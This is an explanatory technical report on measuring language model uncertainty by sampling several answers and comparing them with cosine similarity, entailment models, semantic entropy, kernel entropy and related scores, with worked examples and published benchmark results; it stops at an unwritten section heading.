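# KL Divergence and Cosine Similarity Between Sampled Outputs as Measures of Language Model Uncertainty

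## What does it mean to measure a language model's uncertainty by sampling?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Researchers use that variation to estimate how unsure the model is. They ask the question several times, compare the answers, and compute an uncertainty score, which should be high when the model is likely to be wrong. They often use cosine similarity to measure how close two answers are in meaning, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Many versions need only the model's text, which is often all that providers of commercial models make available.

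### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one token at random. That token joins the text and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is therefore a product:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

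A language model defines a probability distribution over every text it could produce. This distribution is too large to write out, because the number of possible texts of N tokens is the vocabulary size raised to the power N (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023, *Semantic Uncertainty*). In practice, researchers sample a handful of answers and estimate the model's uncertainty from those.

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of Australia?" five times, and it answers Canberra three times and Sydney twice. These sampled answers suggest an answer distribution (the probabilities with which the model gives each distinct answer) of 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney. The estimate is rough, because a model that gave Canberra with probability 0.8 would produce three or fewer Canberras in five draws about a quarter of the time.

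Someone who asked only once would see only one of the two cities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and under identical instructions it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Both answers look equally confident.

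How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. If z(i) is the raw score of token i and T the temperature, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a step at which only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero the likeliest token takes all the probability; as T grows, every token becomes equally likely. There is a trap for anyone who combines sampled text with reported probabilities. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common serving software typically returns the probabilities for T = 1, whatever temperature produced the text.

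The spread of answers therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings. At temperature zero there is no spread to measure. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors on trivia questions best at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced accuracy (favoured by low temperatures) with variety (favoured by high ones). For models that answer questions about images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports that most measures did best near 1. The answer shown to a user can be generated separately from the samples used to measure uncertainty. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) drew five answers at temperature 1.0 to measure uncertainty, and used 0.1 where a method needed only one answer.

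### Why token probabilities are not enough

The standard measure of spread in a probability distribution is entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

with the sum over all possible answers a. For the Australian example, with natural logarithms, H is 0.67. It would be zero if all five answers agreed, and with two possible answers it cannot exceed 0.69.

A researcher with access to token probabilities might compute the entropy of whole texts directly, but this treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over texts is still 0.94, even though the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers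 that share a meaning before computing the entropy, which gives 0.33 in the second case.

A sentence's probability also depends on its length. Each extra token multiplies it by another probability below one, so a long sentence is less probable than a short one that states the same fact. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is a common correction, but Kuhn and colleagues note that it has little theoretical justification, and it made no difference on their trivia questions, where answers are a word or two long.

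### Comparing answers and comparing distributions

Grouping or comparing answers by meaning calls for some device that judges meaning, and two are in wide use. An embedding is a vector, in practice a list of hundreds of numbers, that an encoder model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

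cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Canberra is Australia's capital" implies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and contradicts "The capital of Australia is Sydney". One text can imply another without the reverse being true, so Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. They also attach the question to each answer, because a word like "Paris" implies nothing by itself.

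KL divergence works on distributions, with no reference to individual pairs of answers. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a)).

KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are equal. Let P be the Australian distribution, which gives Canberra probability 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and let Q come from a second model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D(P ‖ Q) is 0.31, while D(Q ‖ P) is 0.23. The value depends on the order of the two distributions and on the choice of Q. A single batch of answers gives only P, so Q must come from another source.

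For comparisons between answers, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, set out a template that covers most published methods:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Score how alike each pair is. Whatever does the scoring is the comparison function, and the resulting table is the similarity matrix.
3. Reduce the table to one number with a summary rule.

Five answers make ten pairs. A crude comparison function gives a pair 1 if both answers name the same city and 0 if they name different cities. Four of the ten Australian pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.4, and the uncertainty score is one minus that average, or 0.6. With cosine similarity or an entailment model, the same table would contain graded values instead of only 0s and 1s.

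### Dispersion, confidence and correctness

The 0.6 measures dispersion, or how far the sampled answers differ from one another. It applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether someone received "Canberra" or "Sydney". Confidence, by contrast, is measured for each answer. By the same crude comparison, "Canberra" agrees with three of the five sampled answers, including itself, so its confidence is 0.6, while "Sydney" agrees with two, so its confidence is 0.4. Lin and colleagues write dispersion as U(x) and confidence as C(x, s) to show that only confidence depends on the answer s. They found that confidence was better than dispersion at predicting which individual answers were right.

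Neither number measures whether the answers are correct. If three answers named Sydney and two named Canberra, instead of the reverse, the dispersion would be the same. If all five named Sydney, the dispersion would be zero and every answer would be wrong. A score based only on disagreement among one model's answers cannot detect this kind of consistent error.

The link between dispersion and correctness is therefore an empirical assumption. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) call this the "consistency hypothesis": an answer that differs more from the other sampled answers is more likely to be incorrect. There is decent evidence that it holds on average. When Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters, the ten answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for trivia questions the model got right and 3.89 for those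 it got wrong. For questions about a supplied passage, the gap was narrower, 1.27 against 1.77. These are averages, so the model could still often give scattered answers to easy questions or repeat the same wrong answer to hard ones.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the matter itself and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei et al., 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini got wrong and which more training data could have corrected.

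Researchers disagree about whether variation among a language model's sampled answers is epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. If a model asked for the capital of Australia sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) would classify the split as epistemic, because the question has one correct answer and the model doesn't know it. That paper reserves "aleatoric" for variation that would remain even if the model had the knowledge, as when a question is ambiguous or its answer can be phrased correctly in several ways. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, label the same split aleatoric, because it is the unpredictability of the response once the model is fixed. They use "epistemic" for uncertainty about whether this was the right model to ask, and estimate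 it by how much more the model's answers differ from other models' answers than from one another.

The dispute is less deep than it looks. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model of analysis. Its example is a coin toss, which counts as random until someone knows the coin's full physical state. The rest of this report uses the definitions of Hamidieh and colleagues because both kinds can then be estimated from sampled text. Aleatoric uncertainty means the spread of outputs under one fixed model and prompt, and epistemic uncertainty means doubt about the model.

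A drawback of that choice is that aleatoric uncertainty in this sense does not indicate whether the question was ambiguous. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that answers can mislead on this point even when a system first spells out the possible readings and then answers each one. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American programme, but a model that has only one of the dates may return it for both, so its answers do not reveal the ambiguity. Conversely, two rewordings of a clear question can draw different answers, which makes the question look ambiguous.

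### Judging an uncertainty score

Once a score exists, researchers test it on questions with known answers. The most common test is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Say two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers score 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Of the six wrong–right pairs, five are in the proper order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Kuhn and colleagues print the definition with "correct" and "incorrect" exchanged, evidently a slip.)

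AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (Wang and Zhang use ten bins) and averages the gap between confidence and the share of right answers, weighting each bin by its size. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, the gap is 0.3. If another ten have a confidence of 0.5 and five are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.15. Dispersion scores are not probabilities, so the evaluator must first fit a conversion using some questions with known answers. Kuhn and colleagues reject calibration measures for free-form answers because the probability of being right would have to include every possible wording of the right answer.

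An abstention curve is closer to practical use. The evaluator discards the questions with the highest uncertainty scores and plots accuracy on the remainder as the discarded share grows. With ten questions and six right answers, accuracy starts at 60%. If the five most uncertain questions include three of the four mistakes, discarding them leaves four right answers out of five, or 80%. Lin and colleagues found a larger gain when they tested LLaMA on trivia questions. Keeping the half with the lowest average disagreement, as judged by an entailment model, raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The curve's height depends on the model's initial accuracy, so evaluators should compare it with the curves for random discarding and a perfect ordering. In the same experiment, the area under the curve was 85.3 out of 100, against 61.2 for random discarding and 87.0 for a perfect ordering.

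### Where the method came from

The idea of comparing a system's outputs with one another developed in machine translation. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to identify bad translations without a reference to check them against. They ran each sentence through the network 30 times and averaged the word-level similarity between the resulting translations. To vary the output they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, rather than temperature. Different translations of an Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika mentioned a silver thread, a carpenter and a coffin. Translations of a sentence that the system handled well were close paraphrases: one used "gap" instead of "split", and only some included "however". The similarity score correlated with human quality ratings at 0.67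 for Romanian to English and 0.60 for Nepali to English, but at only 0.17 for English to German, where nearly all the translations were good and so differed little in quality. For five of the six language pairs, it correlated with the ratings more strongly than the system's own translation probability did.

Kuhn and colleagues applied the comparison to question answering, using ordinary temperature sampling. They kept average word overlap as a baseline and introduced semantic entropy, which predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions. Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model and reported an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. By 2024, according to Wang and Zhang's survey, one method had replaced word overlap with the cosine similarity of embeddings but still averaged over all pairs and subtracted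 the result from one.

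## How is cosine similarity between answers turned into an uncertainty score?

The simplest method is to average the cosine similarities of all pairs of sampled answers and subtract the average from one. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, call the result Semantic Embedding Uncertainty (SEU). For n answers with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

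SEU = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum runs over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

### The average over pairs

In the earlier example, three of the five answers about Australia's capital name Canberra and two name Sydney. If the encoder gives a similarity of 0.95 to two sentences that name the same city in slightly different words, and 0.60 to two that name different cities, then four of the ten pairs match and the average is (4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.74, so SEU is 0.26. Five sentences naming five different cities would score only 0.40 with this encoder, so 0.26 is not as low as it looks. The score is useful for comparing questions scored with the same encoder, but has no fixed meaning beyond that.

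Grewal and colleagues proposed SEU because they found the entailment test too strict. In one of their examples, two answers say that mitochondria supply energy to cells, and one adds "in the body". Their entailment model did not find that each answer implied the other, so semantic entropy would count two meanings. The cosine similarity of the two answers was 0.974.

They tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on three sets of short factual questions. They drew five answers per question at temperature 0.5 and embedded them with the Sentence-BERT encoder. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. SEU had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy throughout, and it matched or beat two baselines that use token probabilities.

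Grewal and colleagues also compared SEU with semantic entropy on NQ Open, a set of real search queries, at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With Llama, SEU accepted 78% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. They take this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. However, loosening the threshold raises both percentages for any score, so the gap between them is a fairer comparison. SEU still does better by this measure, but by less than the acceptance rates alone suggest. Its gap was 52 percentage points with Llama, against 49 for semantic entropy. The gaps were 54 against 49 with Phi and 41 against 33 with Mistral.

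### The degree score

Lin and colleagues had already published a nearly identical measure. They treat the answers as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all n answers, including itself:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and U_Deg = 1 − (1/n²) × Σᵢ dᵢ.

In the Australian example, each Canberra answer has degree 1 + 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60 = 4.1, and each Sydney answer has degree 1 + 0.95 + 3 × 0.60 = 3.75. The five degrees add up to 19.8. Dividing by 25 gives 0.792, so the degree score is 0.208.

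The difference between 0.208 and 0.26 comes entirely from comparing each answer with itself. The similarity matrix has n² entries. The n entries on the diagonal contribute no dissimilarity, and the other n(n − 1) have an average dissimilarity equal to SEU. Therefore

U_Deg = [(n − 1)/n] × SEU,

which here is 4/5 of 0.26. If every question has the same number of samples, this factor is constant, so the two scores rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC. The factor matters only when sample numbers differ: an SEU of 0.26 corresponds to a degree score of 0.208 with five answers but 0.247 with twenty.

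The same quantity can be computed as a variance. *Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) scales every embedding to length one and defines EigenEmbed as the average squared distance from the mean embedding. The paper shows that this equals one minus the squared length of the mean embedding. That squared length is the average of all n² cosine similarities, so EigenEmbed for the Australian answers is also 0.208.

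Lin and colleagues filled the matrix with entailment probabilities or word overlap instead of cosines. Experiments by Nguyen, Gupta and Le therefore give a rough idea of how much the comparison function matters when the summary rule is fixed. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, EigenEmbed had an average AUROC of 0.776, and the original degree score had an average of 0.766.

### Grouping the answers

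The average similarity does not show how the answers are grouped. Suppose five answers to another question all differ in meaning but concern related things, so that every pair has a similarity of 0.74. SEU is again 0.26, although these answers have five different meanings and those in the first example had only two.

Semantic entropy depends only on the grouping. For groups C of answers with the same meaning, it is

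SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

If token probabilities are available, p(C) is the normalised total probability of the answers in the group. Otherwise, p(C) is the group's share of the samples, and researchers call the result discrete semantic entropy. For five samples, a three-to-two split gives an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and five different answers give log 5, or 1.609 nats.

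This rule also discards a lot of information. Five answers can be grouped into only seven combinations of group sizes, so the discrete version takes only seven values and many questions get the same score. The score is also the same whether two groups are close in meaning or unrelated. And the groups may not be well defined, because an entailment model can label A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C.

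Lin and colleagues wanted a graded count of meanings for this reason. Let W be the similarity matrix and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. They compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, and add up how far each falls below one:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

If answers in the same group have a similarity of 1 and answers in different groups have a similarity of 0, the score equals the number of groups, because each group produces one eigenvalue of zero and all other eigenvalues are one. Similarities between 0 and 1 give fractional scores. With an entailment model as the comparison function, ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, while ten answers about the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier, which varied more, scored almost 6. *Position* (2026), which argues that measuring uncertainty in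 language models amounts to clustering, describes the score as an effective number of meanings.

With plain cosine similarity, the eigenvalue score is much closer to an average than this description suggests. A matrix of cosines has no negative eigenvalues, so the formula simplifies to the sum of 1/dᵢ when all degrees are positive. This gives 3/4.1 + 2/3.75 = 1.265 for the Australian answers and 5/3.96 = 1.263 for the five different answers. Neither score is near the true counts of two and five, because cosine similarities of 0.60 or 0.74 link all the answers strongly.

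Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice among these summary rules makes little difference. With the same entailment model, the area under the abstention curve on the trivia questions was 85.3 for the degree score, 85.0 for the eigenvalue score and 84.7 for eccentricity, which measures the answers' distance from their centre using the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates. Average word overlap scored 80.3. Across their experiments, the comparison function mattered more than the summary rule.

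### Kernel entropies

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, combine grouping with graded similarity. They start from a similarity matrix K with no negative eigenvalues and a diagonal that adds up to one. Its eigenvalues then also add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is their entropy:

KLE = −Σ λₖ log λₖ.

This formula is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. Dividing the Australian cosine matrix by five gives a matrix with eigenvalues of 0.794, 0.176 and three of 0.01. The largest mostly reflects what all five sentences have in common, the next reflects the split between the cities, and the small ones reflect differences in wording. Their entropy is 0.627. For the five different answers, whose pairwise cosines are all 0.74, the eigenvalues are 0.792 and four of 0.052, and the entropy is 0.800. Kernel entropy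 therefore distinguishes two sets of answers that have the same average similarity.

Kernel entropy can also distinguish sets of answers that have the same semantic entropy. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born and answers "New York" three times and "Brooklyn" twice. Brooklyn implies New York, but New York does not imply Brooklyn, so an entailment model puts the answers in two groups and semantic entropy is 0.673, as in the Australian case. If the similarity between the groups is 0.90 instead of 0.60, kernel entropy falls from 0.627 to 0.315. The lower value is appropriate if both answers count as correct, but misleading if only one does.

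Nikitin and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models whose ten answers form groups of identical sizes. They also prove that for any grouping there is a matrix K whose kernel entropy equals the semantic entropy. In the Australian example, setting similarities to 1 within groups and 0 between them gives nonzero eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4, and their entropy is 0.673, the same as the semantic entropy.

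In their experiments, Nikitin and colleagues built K from entailment judgements and left kernels on embeddings for later work. They scored each pair of answers in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and used the sum as the strength of the link. They then computed a heat kernel, K = exp(−tL) with L = D − W, and rescaled it. Entry (i, j) of the heat kernel is the amount of heat that reaches answer j after time t if it starts at answer i. Answers linked through many intermediate ones therefore count as similar even if their direct link is weak. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, many disconnected groups give several large eigenvalues and high entropy, while a fully connected network gives one dominant eigenvalue and low entropy. If t is too large, heat spreads evenly through any connected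 network and the entropy drops to nearly zero, so the choice of t matters.

Across 60 combinations of 12 models and five question sets, with ten answers per question, the heat-kernel version beat semantic entropy in most cases. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.77 on trivia and 0.76 against 0.62 on arithmetic word problems. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) did not reproduce this advantage on the same five question sets. It reports averages of 0.78 for the heat kernel and 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.77 and 0.80 with Phi-3-mini. The heat kernel also did no better with Llama 2 7B and 13B, which both teams tested. The teams judged correctness differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

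"Kernel entropy" has a second meaning. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, define predictive kernel entropy as the negative average similarity between different answers:

PKE = −[1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all i ≠ j.

With cosine similarity as the kernel k, predictive kernel entropy is SEU minus one, or −0.74 for the Australian answers, so the two rank questions in the same order. Gruber and Buettner explain where the average comes from. They judge a model by a loss called the kernel score. For one question, this is the average similarity among the model's answers minus twice their average similarity to the correct answer. They prove that the expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance, as squared error does. Predictive kernel entropy is the first term of the kernel score with its sign reversed,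 so it can be computed without the correct answer.

The theory does not guarantee that greater spread means more errors. Taken alone, greater spread lowers the kernel score, but the score also depends on how close the answers are to the correct one. In Gruber and Buettner's text-to-speech experiment, greater spread went with lower loss. In their question-answering experiment, it went with more errors, as is usual. There, they embedded answers from OPT models of several sizes and compared them with a kernel that decays with squared distance. Predictive kernel entropy predicted correctness better than semantic entropy and four other baselines in almost all cases, and cosine similarity gave similar results.

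### Nearest neighbours and distance from the centre

Averages give distant answers as much influence as close ones. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman propose a score that gives more weight to each answer's nearest neighbours, so that one odd answer does less to distort the result. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy is

SNNE = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where f is any comparison function and τ is a positive constant. The exponential magnifies high similarities when τ is small. When τ is large, the formula ranks questions almost exactly as a plain average would. With cosine similarity and τ = 1, the Australian answers score −2.42 and the five different answers −2.41, which is hardly a difference. With τ = 0.1 they score −10.69 and −10.26, because each Canberra or Sydney answer has at least one very close neighbour and the five different answers have none.

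SNNE had an average AUROC of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 with Phi-3-mini over five question sets, against 0.79 and 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. Nearest neighbours probably do not explain the gain, because results barely changed with τ. For Llama, SNNE reached 0.832 at τ = 1 and 0.830 at τ = 100, where it is practically an average. By default, SNNE compares answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, yet the paper's baseline that averages word overlap reached only 0.79. Two averages of word overlap should rank questions in nearly the same order, so some other difference in the implementation probably accounts for much of the gap.

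Embeddings did not improve SNNE either. For summarisation and translation, the paper evaluates uncertainty scores by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the share of the possible quality improvement gained by using a score to choose which outputs to discard. PRR is 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ordering. With quality judged by BERTScore, a similarity measure based on contextual word embeddings, SNNE reached a PRR of 0.64 on summaries with ROUGE-L as the comparison function and 0.56 with cosine similarity. On translations, both reached 0.75.

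The radial dispersion score of Nguyen, Gupta and Le measures distance from the mean embedding ū. For embeddings uᵢ of length one,

RDS = Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. EigenEmbed, the variance form of the degree score, squares the distances and cannot exceed one. It reaches that maximum whenever the embeddings cancel out to a mean of zero, as with two equal groups pointing in opposite directions. Nguyen, Gupta and Le argue that their score remains informative in such cases. The argument is incomplete, because when the mean is zero RDS is just the sum of the individual vectors' coordinate sizes. That depends on how each vector lies relative to the coordinate axes, and not on the angles between answers.

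In their tests, with ten answers at temperature 1, RDS had an average AUROC of 0.789, against 0.776 for EigenEmbed and 0.697 for semantic entropy. A version with ordinary Euclidean distances reached 0.782. Changing how the distances are added up raised AUROC by about one percentage point compared with using the variance.

The table applies the summary rules to three sets of five answers. The first is the Australian set and the third is the birthplace example. It uses the Euclidean version of RDS because the original cannot be computed from similarities alone.

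| Summary rule | Groups of 3 and 2, similarity 0.60 between them | Five different answers, similarity 0.74 | Groups of 3 and 2, similarity 0.90 between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEU | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Degree score | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.064 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.673 | 1.609 | 0.673 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 1.265 | 1.263 | 1.068 |
| Kernel entropy of the cosine matrix | 0.627 | 0.800 | 0.315 |
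| SNNE, τ = 1 | −2.42 | −2.41 | −2.55 |
| SNNE, τ = 0.1 | −10.69 | −10.26 | −11.05 |
| Radial dispersion, Euclidean | 2.25 | 2.28 | 1.26 |

### Adding token probabilities

All the rules so far, apart from the original form of semantic entropy, can work from text alone. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine similarity with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. They score the particular answer y shown to the user:

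CoCoA = u_info(y) × (1/n) × Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ)).

The factor u_info measures how improbable the answer's tokens are, for example as −log p(y). The rest of the formula is the average dissimilarity between the answer shown and the n sampled answers, where g is the function that compares two answers.

A Canberra answer from the Australian set has an average dissimilarity of 1 − 4.1/5 = 0.18, and a Sydney answer has one of 1 − 3.75/5 = 0.25. Suppose the model gave the Canberra sentence probability 0.6 and the Sydney sentence 0.4. Then −log p is 0.51 for Canberra and 0.92 for Sydney, and multiplying each by its dissimilarity gives combined scores of 0.09 and 0.23. The Sydney answer is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the Canberra answer by dissimilarity alone, and 2.5 times as uncertain by the combined score.

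Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not use cosine similarity. Their comparison function was a cross-encoder, a network that reads both texts together and outputs a similarity between 0 and 1. These are the PRR figures for Llama 3.1 8B when the answer shown takes the likeliest token at every step:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
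|---|---|---|---|
| Degree score, entailment model | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| −log p of the answer | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| CoCoA, using −log p | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

The combination helped most in translation. In summarisation, the degree score was of little use, and most of the combined score's success came from token probability. Adding the two factors worked less well than multiplying them. Replacing the dissimilarity to the shown answer with the average over all pairs also worked less well, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that confidence predicts individual errors better than dispersion does. A drawback of multiplication is that if all the samples agree, the second factor is close to zero, so the product is too, no matter how improbable the answer was.

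Another way to use token probabilities is to weight the samples by them. When Nguyen, Gupta and Le did this with radial dispersion, the average AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.797. Weighting did little for SNNE on question answering, where the average AUROC rose by 0.01 with two of six models and was unchanged, to two decimal places, with the other four.

### Number of samples, temperature and answer length

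A few samples are often enough to be useful. Lin and colleagues found that even three answers per question greatly improved accuracy when the model could decline the questions it was most uncertain about. More samples bring an estimate closer to the value unlimited sampling would give, but some scores are biased when samples are few. Gruber and Buettner prove that the average over distinct pairs is unbiased for any sample of two or more, whereas entropy estimates tend to be too low. If a model's true distribution is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, its entropy is 0.673, but the average estimate from five perfectly grouped answers is only 0.56, partly because all five sometimes name the same city.

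Grouping errors add to the problem. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether pairs of texts are equivalent, and allows for mistakes. The proof assumes that the judge links two texts with one fixed probability if they have the same meaning and a lower one if they don't. As the number of texts grows, spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, then recovers the groups increasingly well, and the estimated entropy converges to the true entropy. The result covers random mistakes, but more samples would not correct a judge that always confuses the same two meanings.

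Sampling more answers gives a more accurate estimate of dispersion, but not necessarily a better predictor of errors. Nguyen, Gupta and Le varied the number of answers sampled from Falcon3-7B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The AUROC of EigenEmbed was 0.604 with 5 answers, 0.662 with 10, 0.643 with 20 and 0.636 with 40, while that of radial dispersion rose from 0.602 to 0.675 and then levelled off. Nguyen, Gupta and Le suggest that extra low-probability answers add noise. EigenEmbed's declines are small and come from one model, so it is safer to conclude that sampling more than ten answers brought little benefit.

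The useful number also depends on temperature. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman measured the AUROC of SNNE for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Temperature | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Five answers sampled at temperature 1 worked better than twenty sampled at 0.5 or 2.0. At 0.5, the answers vary too little to distinguish many questions. At 2.0, random variation hides which answers are most likely under the model, though more samples partly average it out. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best, but they used an older model and a different score, so the best temperature does not necessarily carry over.

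A model's outputs can differ even at temperature zero, where they should be identical. Liu describes an experiment by Atil and colleagues (2024) in which six models ran the same eight tasks five times at temperature zero. None of the models produced identical text across all runs of every task, though many of the differing texts had the same meaning. The suspected cause is rounding in the graphics processors, so dispersion at this setting partly reflects the hardware.

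Longer answers are especially hard to group. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman report that answers to standard question sets averaged 2.3 words with Llama 2 7B, 4.1 with Llama 3.1 8B and 4.9 with Phi-3-mini. On SQuAD, average answer length had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups the entailment model found. Longer answers contain more details, and any difference in detail can break mutual entailment. When all ten answers to a question are in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is always log 10, or 2.303, so it can't rank such questions by uncertainty.

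Graded scores do not have this ceiling. For summaries by Phi-3-mini, again with quality judged by BERTScore, the PRR was 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.48 for the degree score and 0.58 for average word overlap. All these outputs were single sentences, though. An embedding represents a whole text with one vector, and these results don't show whether a single wrong fact in a longer text would noticeably change that vector.

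### Cost

Generating the answers usually takes most of the compute, because each sample is another full run of the language model. Comparing them takes less, but the amount depends on the comparison function. Cosine similarity requires one encoder run per answer and then simple arithmetic for each pair, so ten answers require ten encoder runs and 45 cosines. An entailment model has to process every pair in both directions to fill the matrix, which takes 90 runs for ten answers and 380 for twenty. CoCoA compares only the answer shown with each sample, so it requires one comparison per sample.

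The summary rule itself adds almost no computation. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman criticise Kernel Language Entropy because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of answers. But ten answers need only on the order of a thousand elementary operations, which Nikitin and colleagues rightly call negligible beside a single run of either model.

Grewal and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling. They trained a small network to predict, from the language model's internal state, a probability distribution over vectors representing the meaning of the whole answer. At each token, they drew several vectors from that distribution and averaged their pairwise cosine similarities. The score is one minus the median of these averages over all tokens, with a correction for length. It predicted errors better than the length-normalised probability of a single answer, but generally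 less well than SEU with five answers. It also requires additional training and access to the model's internals, so someone who can only query a commercial model cannot use it.

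## Does cosine similarity detect that two answers disagree on a fact?

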